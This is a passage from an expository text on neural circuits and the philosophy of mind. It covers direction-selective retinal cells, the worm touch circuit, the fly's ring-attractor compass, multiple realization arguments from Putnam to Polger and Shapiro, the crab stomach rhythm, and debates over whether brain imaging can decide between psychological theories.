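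They traced six of the ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells. The two kinds of cell came close together at 9,260 places, of which 831 were synapses. Starburst cells on the null side made 524 of the synapses, and those on the preferred side made 41. Many of the other close approaches would have looked like contacts under a light microscope, which probably explains the earlier disagreement.

A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion receives inhibition from starburst cells on its right, through branches that point left. A starburst branch releases the most inhibitor when something moves outward along it, from the cell body to the tip. Leftward (null) motion travels outward along these branches, so they strongly inhibit the ganglion cell just as the light excites it. Rightward motion travels inward along the same branches, which then release little inhibitor, so the excitation gets through.

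In the map, some starburst cells lay off to one side of the ganglion cell, where their position favoured neither direction. About three-quarters of their synapses were on branches that pointed closer to the null direction than a straight line between the two cells did. The ganglion cell therefore seems to select individual branches, so a list of connected cells would have missed part of the rule.

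How a starburst branch gets its own direction preference is less certain. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014) reports that slow-responding inputs tend to connect near the cell body and faster ones further out. Outward motion would reach the slow inputs first, so their delayed signals would coincide with those from the faster inputs. Barlow and Levick had rejected this conjunction scheme for the ganglion cell, but it appears to operate one stage earlier.

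Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, removed the starburst branches' own preference for outward motion, and the ganglion cells still preferred one direction almost as strongly. They traced this to a second mechanism, differences in timing between excitation and inhibition. The uneven wiring still matters, though. In *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner*, mice with disrupted activity in the developing retina had less uneven connections in the circuit for horizontal motion and weaker tuning to it. The circuit for vertical motion kept its tuning.

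### What a worm does when something touches it

The worm *C. elegans* crawls backwards when touched lightly near the head and forwards when touched lightly near the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, explained this behaviour with a circuit of six touch-sensing neurons, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons.

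Earlier work had already identified the touch-sensing cells. The wiring diagram showed which cells those neurons connect to and which routes lead to the motor neurons. The researchers then killed the candidate cells with a laser, usually by destroying the cell that would have produced them, and tested how the worms responded to touch.

Testing every pair of the worm's neurons with a laser and a microscope would have been infeasible, but the diagram narrowed the search to five pairs of interneurons, which allow only 31 combinations.

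The killing experiments showed, as the diagram could not, that touch to the tail works through the PVC interneurons and touch to the head works through AVD. As the worm matures, a second route through AVB joins the one for head touch, which gives the adult a spare. The touch cells also connect to many neurons that probably have nothing to do with the escape, and the photographs don't show which connections are irrelevant.

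According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, PVM, one of the six touch-sensing cells, responds to gentle touch, but worms don't need it to escape, and it can't trigger an escape by itself. Someone who relied on recordings alone would have included it in the escape circuit.

These lesions were far more informative than the ones in the microprocessor. The experimenters chose the input, a light touch at a known place, whereas the chip study had no such control over its input. The output was a movement in one of two directions. Killing a cell could therefore abolish one response and leave the other intact, which helped rule out general ill health as the cause. The worm's circuit is also short, with only one or two layers of interneurons between the skin and the motor neurons.

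### The fly's compass

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when its head points in a particular direction, even in the dark. In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1994) proposed a mechanism now called a ring attractor. The cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by the heading each one prefers. Neighbours excite each other, and cells on opposite sides inhibit each other. One cluster of active cells, called the bump, suppresses all the rest and sustains itself without input. Two further sets of cells copy the bump's activity to the next position, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active than the other and moves the bump round the circle.

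In the fruit fly, the cells actually sit in a ring, although the circle was only a way of drawing the connections and did not require this. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported the finding in 2015, in an experiment that *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes. They held a fly's head still while it walked on a foam ball floating on air, surrounded by a display that moved as the fly turned. They imaged neurons now called E-PG cells, which divide a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, into 16 wedges. About five or six neighbouring wedges were active at a time, and this active patch moved round the ring as the fly turned. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* notes that the patch persists in darkness and shifts in the opposite direction to the fly's turn.

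A recording like this shows what the activity represents, but other circuits could produce the same bump. The ring model predicted that the cells that move the bump would be active slightly ahead of it, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* found this in a cell type called P-EN. The model also predicted that two bumps could not coexist. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump, and the original one disappeared. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) mapped the synapses and found connection patterns that theorists had proposed for holding the heading in the dark and updating it during turns.

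In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, Pisokas (2021) presents the circuit as an answer to Jonas and Kording and explains the steps so that others can repeat them. The difficulty is that the fly's compass cells connect the ring, a closed loop of eight segments, to the protocerebral bridge, which has an open row of nine compartments on each side of the brain.

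Pisokas sorted the neurons into four types by how they connect, numbered the compartments and drew an arrow for each connection. For example, E-PG cells carry the signal from segment 3 of the ring to compartment 3 on both sides of the bridge. P-EG cells bring it back to segment 3, which helps sustain the bump. P-EN cells bring it back to segment 2 from one side and to segment 4 from the other, which is the shift the theory requires. Delta7 cells spread inhibition over the whole bridge. Then he merged neurons that receive and send the same signals. The cells serving compartments 1 and 9 both connect to segment 1, so merging them joins the ends of the row and leaves a ring of eight.

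But Pisokas relied on more than anatomy. His map came from light microscopy, and he assumed that overlapping fibres connect. He used the recorded bumps to decide which neurons to merge. When he simulated the circuit, he searched for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, and he says that the ring-shaped wiring suggests this function but does not prove it.

However, the wiring includes P-EG cells, which have no counterpart in the classic models. In simulations, they steady the bump in the dark, but silencing them has no effect while the fly can see a landmark. An experimenter who silenced them in a lit arena would wrongly conclude that the compass doesn't use them.

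Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, came closer to deriving the compass from its wiring. This is hard because, in theory, even small irregularities in a ring attractor make the bump drift towards a few favoured headings, and the real wiring is far from perfectly regular. They kept the measured connections fixed and adjusted only unknown quantities such as thresholds and time constants, using one set of values for each cell type. The resulting network held a heading and tracked turns at a range of speeds. Because they could not adjust individual synapses, this behaviour must depend largely on the wiring. In Liu's comparison, the real wiring held a bump in 42% of parameter settings, against at most 10% for shuffled versions. However, Duan, Dong and Fiete already knew which circuit to choose and what it should do.

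Different circuits can perform the same function. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, compared the circuits of the fly and the locust, whose inhibitory cells connect in different patterns. In simulation, both circuits could work as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster and the locust's coped better with noise. Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, conclude that many circuits could encode a heading, so knowing the function would not be enough to determine the wiring.

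### What the four circuits have in common

In all four cases, researchers could state the task as a question with a measurable answer: where the sound is, which way the light is moving, which end of the worm someone touched, or which way the fly is facing. They could vary the answer at will and see what changed in the cells.

Researchers could also find the same cell, or another of its type, in each animal they studied. A worm's AVD is the same cell in every worm. The other three circuits consist of a few cell types, each repeated many times, so a result from one cell applies to its neighbours and to other animals.

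Fewer of the studies began with a candidate procedure. Jeffress proposed his 42 years before the evidence from the owl, and the ring model came 21 years before the recordings in the fly. Barlow and Levick worked out their two schemes partway through their experiments, but before the test that distinguished between the schemes. The worm's touch response hardly needed a theory, since anyone could guess that it was a chain from sensory cells to muscles.

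Interventions also supported each explanation. The worm researchers killed cells, Konishi's laboratory numbed a relay station, and Kim's group used light to move the bump of activity in the fly's brain. In the retina, drugs that block GABA, the chemical starburst cells use to inhibit other cells, remove the preference for one direction of motion.

The owl, retina and fly circuits are also easier to work out because the layout of the tissue corresponds to the quantity being computed. Depth in the nucleus laminaris represents a delay, the angle of a starburst branch represents a direction of motion, and position on the ring represents a heading. Anyone who knows the quantity can therefore see it in the anatomy. We have no reason to expect this in most of the brain. The direction cells in rats that inspired the ring model, for example, are not arranged in a ring.

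Four successes can't show that these conditions are enough, and the experiments on monkeys' decisions suggest that they are not. Those experiments also had a well-defined task, a candidate procedure (adding up evidence) and targeted silencing, but researchers still disagree about what area LIP contributes. The experiments lacked a small set of cell types that could be found again and a short path from the senses to the measured response. Even a small circuit with identifiable cells may not have a unique answer, since the crab's stomach circuit can produce the same rhythm with many different settings.

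### Whether these were bottom-up successes

The retina provides the strongest evidence that bottom-up analysis can succeed. Barlow and Levick's recordings counted against both of the main theories of direction selectivity available in 1965. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had explained it in the cat's cortex by the arrangement of zones that respond to light and dark, but the rabbit's cells preferred the same direction for black and white spots. Werner Reichardt's account of insect vision resembled the conjunction scheme, which the recordings also counted against. Barlow and Levick inferred the veto from their data.

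Evidence from the parts has also corrected theories that seemed secure, for example in mammalian hearing. Some structure is visible in wiring alone. When Liu positioned the fly's compass cells using only their connections, the cells formed an almost even ring.

The objection to these examples is that no one used the parts to find out what any of the circuits was for. An even ring shows that the cells represent something circular, which might be a heading, the time of day or the phase of a stride. Seelig and Jayaraman could identify it as heading because they knew which way the fly was facing. Researchers who moved a spot across the retina in two directions already supposed that direction might matter, and Konishi started with an owl that turned towards sounds. None of the four therefore counts as bottom-up analysis in the strict sense. In each case the researchers knew the function, or found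 it by testing the animal with well-chosen stimuli, and used the parts to find out how the circuit performs it.

That is a smaller achievement than reading function from a wiring diagram, but it can help researchers interpret later diagrams. Briggman and colleagues also mapped a second retina without first recording from it. The starburst branches that connected to a ganglion cell mostly pointed one way, as they had in the first retina. This asymmetry would have been unexplained before 2011, but a researcher can now use it to predict which direction of motion the cell preferred.

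## Multiple realization: whether one function with many mechanisms makes psychology autonomous

A circuit worked out in one animal helps to explain another animal only if both perform the function in the same way. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds by comparing arrival times at the two ears, but they seem to do it by different procedures. Philosophers call it multiple realization when one high-level kind, such as a function or a mental state, occurs in physically different forms. Many have concluded from it that psychology is autonomous, meaning that psychologists can explain the mind, and test their explanations, without looking at the brain. If they are right, psychologists could at best learn from bottom-up analysis how a brain carries out a process they had already described.

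### Why pain might not be a brain state

In the late 1950s some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state simply is a kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam objected in a 1967 paper, which Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes at length. Putnam's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a particular physical-chemical state of the brain, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain can be.
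2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, but their brains are so different that they probably have no such state in common.
3. So pain is probably not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

Defenders of the identity theory meant it to cover every mental kind. A critic therefore needs only one kind that two species share but realize differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out. Whether such a kind exists is a question about animals that biologists could check. Putnam did not compare the pain mechanisms of octopuses and mammals. He allowed that evolution might have produced the same physical state in every species that feels pain, but thought this an ambitious hypothesis.

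### Why a law about money is not a law of physics

Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mental states to scientific laws. He used it against reductionism, the view that the laws of every other science follow from those of physics once we match up the terms. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* gives a simple example of deriving one science's law from another's. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' law.

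Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, denied that psychology would reduce in this way:

1. Psychology reduces to neuroscience only if each kind in its laws matches a kind in the laws of neuroscience, and the match is itself a law (a "bridge law").
2. If a psychological kind has many realizations, it matches only a long list of different neural states joined by "or".
3. A list of unlike states is not a kind, so it cannot appear in a law.
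4. So if psychological kinds have many realizations, psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law in economics, which predicts that when two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the one that is intrinsically worth more and spend the other. People pay with wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but a physical description that covered all payments would be a long list of dissimilar events, and no law of physics is stated in terms of such a list.

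The third premise is the least obvious, and Fodor defends it by example. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat, but he doubts that this is a law.

Fodor disputed the reductionist idea that psychology exists only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull. He argued that even if we could easily inspect brains, "we wouldn't know what to look for". Jonas and Kording reached a similar conclusion from the microprocessor 43 years later. Fodor also suspected that the categories of neuroscience might cut across those of psychology, in which case even a complete neuroscience would lack the categories that psychology needs. He presented this as an open empirical possibility.

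### The square peg

Putnam later gave a different argument, about explanation, using an example that Jaworski (2002) quotes in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. If the peg is 15/16 of an inch wide, its diagonal is about 1.33 inches, so its corners catch on the rim of the round hole. The sizes and shapes of the peg and holes, together with the rigidity of the peg and the board, explain why the peg goes through one hole and not the other.

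Someone with unlimited computing power could instead start from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate that the peg's particles will pass through one region and not the other. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The calculation leaves out the shapes, and a brass peg would need a new one. The geometrical explanation covers both pegs and also shows that shaving off the corners would let the peg through. Gao and Ganguli had a similar reason for preferring short descriptions of circuits to full simulations.

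The example is convincing, but it doesn't depend on multiple realization. Putnam wrote in a footnote that psychological states would not be identical to their physical realizations even if only ordinary protoplasm could realize human psychology. The same intuition appears in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates complains about people who would explain why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews. Their description would leave out his reasons, even though it covers only one physical case.

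Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that Putnam confuses explaining too much with failing to explain. The peg's green colour doesn't explain why it fits, because colour has no effect on fit. The particles do have an effect, since they make up the peg and hold it rigid, so an account of them is an explanation even if it contains more detail than interests us.

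Sober's own example is smoking. Suppose cigarette smoke (P) always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and causes lung cancer (Q) with some probability. That probability is a weighted average:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P)

Suppose a quarter of smokers inhale ingredient A₁, which gives 30% of them cancer, and the rest inhale A₂, which gives 10% of them cancer. Then smoking causes cancer in 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 15% of smokers. If manufacturers change the tobacco so that half inhale A₁, the figure rises to 20%. The statement about smoking is more general, but the statement about the two ingredients explains why the figure changed and predicts each smoker's risk better.

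Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. He is right that neither is always better, but once the question is fixed, there can be reasons other than taste to prefer one explanation. For example, someone who wants to know which pegs will fit needs to know their geometry, while someone who wants to know why a peg splintered needs to know about the grain of the wood.

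Sober also disputes Fodor's claim that a law cannot contain alternatives joined by "or". Water at a given pressure boils at any temperature above a threshold, which means that it boils at 101 degrees, or at 102, and so on. If that can be a law, then laws can contain lists of alternatives. Fodor later answered that such a list may appear in a bridge law only if it also appears in laws at its own level, as the list of temperatures does.

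### Jade and pain

Kim's objection is more threatening, because he accepts multiple realization and argues that it prevents psychology from being a unified science. His example is jade, which is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then discover that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" is two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

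Evidence about one kind of thing should not count as evidence about everything on an arbitrary list that includes it. If it did, a pile of green emeralds would confirm that everything that is either an emerald or a sapphire is green, and therefore that sapphires are green. Kim grants that we can also describe emeralds as "African or non-African", but that list is harmless because the two groups are alike in the ways that determine colour.

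Kim then asks why pain should differ from jade. Suppose experiments show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. This happens because of how human brains are wired, so if Martians feel pain through a completely different mechanism, we have no reason to expect the same of them. If pain has wildly different realizations, then, there will be separate theories of human, reptile and Martian pain, with no single science covering them all. Each theory could reduce to the biology of its own species, which Kim calls local reduction. On his account, multiple realization therefore divides psychology into theories that neuroscience can explain, although it was meant to show that psychology is autonomous.

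Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, a sequel to the 1974 paper, replied that jade is a bad model for pain. Jade just is jadeite or nephrite, but the list of mechanisms for pain is open, because whatever plays the right role in a creature's mental life counts as pain, including mechanisms nobody has yet imagined. Whether laws hold across all these mechanisms depends on what the world is like. Fodor wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains" (quoted in Loewer 2009, *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*). He admitted that he did not know why such different mechanisms should produce the same regularities.

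Ned Block offered a partial answer, the Disney principle, which Akand (2015) discusses. A teapot can talk in a cartoon, but in the real world the laws of nature limit what kinds of things can be built to talk. Things that do the same difficult job may therefore have more in common than they seem to.

Two one-digit adders, one with the five gates described earlier and one built entirely from NAND gates, share every property that follows from the fact that they add. For example, swapping the two numbers never changes the answer. But they can fail differently. Breaking the fourth gate of the five-gate adder loses some of the carries, and the NAND version has no corresponding gate. Fodor is right about generalizations that follow from the role itself, and Kim is right about those that depend on the mechanism. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many of psychology's laws are of each kind.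 The law about pain and anxiety looks like one that depends on the mechanism, unless causing anxiety is part of what makes a state pain.

### Reducing memory to molecules

John Bickle, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, thinks that reduction succeeds despite multiple realization. One of his arguments starts from the textbook reduction of a gas's temperature to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The molecules constantly change their positions and speeds, so the same temperature has a new physical realization at every instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of realization, by different states of one system at different times, the more radical type. It doesn't block the reduction, because all those arrangements have the same average kinetic energy. So what matters is whether the realizers share some lower-level property, even if they differ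 in everything else.

Bickle also argues that biologists have found such shared properties for the mind. When an animal turns a short-term memory into a long-term one, its neurons activate a chain of molecules that ends with a protein called CREB, which switches on genes. Sea slugs, fruit flies and mice all use versions of this chain. Disrupting it in a mouse or a fly can impair long-term memory while leaving short-term memory largely intact.

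This is good evidence against the assumption that distant species must differ at every level. It's weaker evidence that memory as psychologists study it has only one realization. Two chips with identical transistors can run different programs. Similarly, a shared way of strengthening connections doesn't determine what a memory represents or how the animal uses it, because those depend on how the cells are connected.

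### When a difference counts

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attacked Putnam's second premise in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). They pointed out that neuroscientists routinely compare brains across species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of many mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers, and much of what we know about human vision began with experiments on monkeys. Such comparisons would make little sense if each species realized vision in its own way.

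They also argued that philosophers had compared coarse psychological kinds with fine neural ones. "Hunger" in humans and octopuses is a very loose match, because it requires only a state that sends the animal looking for food. If we describe the two species' brains just as loosely, their brains may match too. If we describe their brains in fine detail, we should describe their hunger in the same detail, and then an octopus's hunger isn't much like ours. Either way, the one-to-many pattern may disappear.

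This weakens the stock examples considerably, but some differences remain when task and mechanism are described at the same level of detail. The owl and the gerbil share a fairly specific task, working out a sound's direction from delays of millionths of a second, and descriptions of how they do it differ even though they are no more detailed than the description of the task.

Lawrence Shapiro looked for a principled way to decide such cases. He argued that two corkscrews that differ only in colour, or one of steel and one of aluminium, are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because the difference has nothing to do with how they remove corks. A waiter's corkscrew, which uses a simple lever, and a winged corkscrew, which uses gears, are two. He and Thomas Polger turned this into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In plain terms, two systems count as different realizations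 of a kind only if:

1. one science puts them in the same kind;
2. another science puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that make them different for the second science are among the features that make them the same for the first, so that they do the same thing by different means;
4. the difference is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind, such as one of them doing the job slightly better.

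The test is stricter than any Putnam or Fodor used, and Polger and Shapiro think that few mental kinds clearly pass it. Applying it still requires judgement. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, treats the same two corkscrews as having one mechanism, a screw and a pull, and calls the kind "variably" rather than "multiply" realizable. Both classifications are sensible, and they differ on whether the lever is part of the mechanism.

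The circuits described earlier give mixed results on Polger and Shapiro's test. The owl and the gerbil probably pass, since the owl's map of delays and the gerbil's comparison of two totals are different procedures for finding a direction. The fly and locust compasses are less clear. Both can work as ring attractors, so they use the same procedure, and their differences in speed and resistance to noise may be only the ordinary variation that the fourth condition rules out.

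### A crab's stomach rhythm

The most thorough biological evidence comes from a non-psychological circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about once a second. In each cycle, a group of pacemaker cells fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. As in the worm, researchers can find the same neurons in every animal.

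Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the parts must be set for this rhythm to work. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), they reduced the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses. They combined several versions of each cell, which differed in how readily their membranes pass various currents, with many strengths for each synapse, including zero. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

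About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues compared the cycle lengths, burst lengths and gaps between bursts in these circuits with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the natural range on every measure. Some of them produced almost indistinguishable activity despite having very different cells and synapses. Izquierdo and Beer found the same degeneracy in their simulated worms.

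Simulations can show only that such variety is possible, but measurements suggest that it exists in real animals. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured three potassium currents in crab LP neurons and found that each varied two- to fourfold from animal to animal, even though healthy crabs produce very similar rhythms.

The circuit's settings also change within one animal. More than 20 neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, reach the ganglion through a nerve or in the blood. If researchers cut the nerve, the rhythm slows or stops. In many preparations it returns within days without the modulators, because the neurons have adjusted, so one system realizes the same function in different ways at different times. Modulators also produce the reverse of multiple realization, since several of them switch on the same current in different sets of neurons and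 so produce different rhythms from the same wiring.

The stomach rhythm meets the first condition of the philosophers' test, since physiologists count all these circuits as producing the pyloric rhythm. It also seems to meet the third, because the currents and synapses that vary are the ones that produce the rhythm. It is doubtful that it meets the second. Two crabs with a fourfold difference in one current have the same neurons, the same kinds of channel and much the same connections, so a biologist would usually classify their circuits as one kind with different parameter values. Piccinini would call this variable realization. A stronger case would need two circuits that work differently. For example, PY might fire late in one animal because LP inhibited it, and late in another because its own currents delayed it. Prinz's simulations allow for such cases, since some synapses can be set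 to zero, but variation in a current does not establish that real crabs differ in this way.

### What follows for reduction and for method

The 450,000 working circuits closely resemble the "or" lists that Fodor thought no law could contain. Yet cellular physiology explains the rhythm, because one set of equations for currents and synapses shows why each combination works. Fodor wrote that neuroscience might explain why different neural states have the same effects, and that the main purpose of reduction is to describe the mechanisms by which events obey a higher-level law. So his argument, if it succeeds, rules out translating psychology into neuroscience term by term, but it doesn't rule out explaining each case in neural terms. Kim's local reductions require little more than such explanations.

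Autonomy of method is a separate claim. It requires that facts about the brain make no difference to which psychological theory we should accept. This doesn't follow from multiple realization, which gives some reason to expect the opposite. If several mechanisms can perform one function, psychologists can't safely infer an animal's mechanism from the function alone. They need evidence from inside the animal or from its finer behaviour. Whether brain data have in fact decided between psychological theories depends on the research record. Fodor himself gave neuroscience a role, since he expected lower-level sciences to explain exceptions to psychological laws.

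The argument does support a modest kind of independence. Loewer's weaker view is that a biologist can have good evidence for a law such as Mendel's without knowing how physics makes it true. Similarly, Konishi's laboratory learned that owls use time differences before anyone had found the delay lines.

Because of degeneracy, researchers who work from the parts upwards can easily go wrong by averaging their measurements. Suppose, in a made-up circuit, that the rhythm works whenever the product of two conductances lies between 15 and 17. Three healthy animals have the pairs 2 and 8, 4 and 4, and 8 and 2. Each conductance averages about 4.7, and the product of the averages is about 22, so a model built from them fails. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues (2002) demonstrated the same problem in simulated neurons, where a cell with the average settings of a group did not behave like the group.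 A researcher who measures one conductance in one animal and the second in another may also never see the rule that connects them. In the made-up circuit, all three animals follow that rule, so finding it would provide the shared lower-level property that reductionists look for.

Animals with the same behaviour may also respond differently to the same intervention. Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Marder (2009) used a computer to connect pairs of crab neurons with artificial synapses and to add an artificial current, and they could set the strength of each. They then added serotonin or a second modulator. On average both drugs made the pairs alternate faster, but at some settings the rhythm slowed. A drug trial or lesion study that reports only the average would not show those cases.

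Stress can expose such differences. In 2012 Marder's laboratory warmed the stomach circuits of crabs. From about 7 to 23°C, the rhythm sped up but kept its order and proportions in every animal. Above that, it broke down differently in different crabs, then recovered on cooling. Nothing in the rhythm recorded at ordinary temperatures had indicated how each crab's circuit would fail.

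## Whether brain data can decide between theories of cognition

Psychology would be autonomous in practice if brain measurements never changed which psychological theory researchers accepted. In 2006 Max Coltheart, who studies reading and its disorders, wrote that no functional imaging study had so far produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories. Functional imaging tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity.

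Coltheart also said he would be proved wrong if someone stated two psychological theories, identified a pattern of imaging data that one predicts and the other rules out, and showed that an experiment had found that pattern or its absence. He required only that the data make one theory more likely, not certain.

Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, argues that no experiment could pass this test as Coltheart applied it. Coltheart wanted theories "expressed solely at the psychological level", which mention inputs, outputs and mental functions but no places in the brain. On its own, such a theory predicts nothing about where blood will flow. Carlo Umiltà, for example, had asked whether one system or two control deliberate attention and attention captured by a sudden event, and cited imaging that showed two brain networks. Coltheart answered that the one-system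 and two-system theories were about the brain.

Roskies addresses this by adding a bridging assumption that activity in different areas is evidence of different functions, and activity in the same area is evidence of the same function. Coltheart had already accepted that function maps onto brain structure in some systematic way. Under Roskies's assumption, Umiltà's data favour two systems.

How strongly brain data can support one theory of cognition over another depends on how often the assumption that each area has its own single function fails. A chip can contain two identical adders in different corners, or use one adder both to keep score and to move a character. Roskies grants that brains do both. The visual cortex repeats similar circuits for different parts of the visual field, and one area can serve several functions. She thinks different areas are still much more likely to be doing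 different jobs than the same one. That seems right for most large differences between brain networks, but it doesn't give a probability for any particular case.

In 2004 Coltheart had argued, more extremely, that facts about the brain cannot constrain theories of mental processing at all, just as knowledge of a computer's hardware reveals nothing serious about its software. This is true of a computer's wiring, since the 6502's netlist doesn't show which game is running. But a computer's activity does reveal its software, because an engineer can record the signals arriving from memory and read off the instructions one by one. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Coltheart allows that imaging can test a cognitive theory once someone adds proposals about how the brain carries out the processes the theory describes.

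### Henson's reply

Coltheart was answering the neuroscientist Richard Henson, who had argued in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) that psychologists can use imaging data as another measurement, alongside speed and accuracy. One of his examples was recognition memory. Sometimes people remember the moment they saw a word, and sometimes they only know that it is familiar. Some psychologists attribute these experiences to two memory processes. Others propose a single scale of memory strength, on which people say "remember" above a high threshold and "know" above a lower one. Psychologists had struggled to decide between the theories using behavioural experiments, because the single-scale theory can also reproduce much of the data.

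Henson's imaging study found more activity in the left parietal cortex for "remember" answers and more in the right prefrontal cortex for "know" answers. If the answers differed only along a single scale, such as memory strength, they should produce stronger or weaker versions of the same pattern. The opposite differences in the two areas therefore favour two processes. Henson calls this forward inference. It requires only that the two patterns differ in kind, not that we know what either area does.

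Coltheart objected that a single-scale theorist could explain the prefrontal activity as extra checking when a memory falls near a threshold. Henson (2006), in *What Has (Neuro)psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?*, replied that this is a third theory, with two processes, only one of which is memory. Later studies that allowed for checking still linked familiarity to the perirhinal cortex and recollection to the hippocampus and parietal cortex. This looks like ordinary scientific progress, in which the first result ruled out the simplest single-scale theory and new experiments tested an amended version.

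Henson also applied Coltheart's standard to a question Coltheart thought settled, whether people need a word's meaning to read aloud an irregularly spelled word such as "yacht". Coltheart cited four patients who had lost much of their knowledge of meanings but still read such words normally. Henson cited 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys that knowledge. The more of it they had lost, the worse they read irregular words, and three who read normally at first got worse as the disease progressed. Neither set of patients settles the question, because the disease could be spreading into neighbouring tissue that handles reading, and Coltheart's four may have kept enough meaning to read the words. Henson concluded that no single dataset refutes a theory, whether it comes from behaviour or from the brain.

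### Reading a mental process off an active area

Imaging researchers often reason in the opposite direction, inferring a mental process from an active brain area, which is called reverse inference. In one study, part of the striatum, a region associated with reward, was more active in mother rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That doesn't follow, because the striatum may be active for other reasons. Similarly, transistors on the 6502 switched in step with brightness without computing it.

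Russell Poldrack and Anthony Wagner recommended reverse inference in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*. Two years later, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack measured how much evidence it provides. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre-wide cube in Broca's area, a region long associated with language.

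| | Area active | Area not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Bayes' theorem combines these rates with how likely language seemed beforehand:

odds of language after seeing activity = odds before × (0.191 / 0.085)

The ratio, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3, and it multiplies the odds that language is involved. If language seemed 50% likely before the scan, the probability rises to 69%. If it seemed only 20% likely, the probability rises to 36%, so language is still probably not involved.

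Poldrack found that smaller regions are more informative. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. The region researchers often call Broca's area is about the size of a 28-millimetre cube. The calculation also relies on the database's coarse labels. "Language" covers grammar, speech sounds and meaning, so even a strong result would not show which of these the area was handling. Poldrack advises supporting a reverse inference with behavioural evidence, which raises the prior odds that the mental process was involved.

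### Sketches or finished explanations

A well-supported psychological theory can still omit how the brain does what the theory describes. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, hold that such a theory is a sketch of a mechanism. It names functions but not the structures that perform them, and neuroscientists complete the explanation by filling in those structures. For example, Alan Baddeley's model of working memory has a box that stores and rehearses speech sounds and another that combines information from several senses. On this view, each box is a placeholder for something in the brain. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, quotes their argument that psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience because a mechanism's parts and their arrangement limit which functions they can perform, and the functions limit what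 the parts could be.

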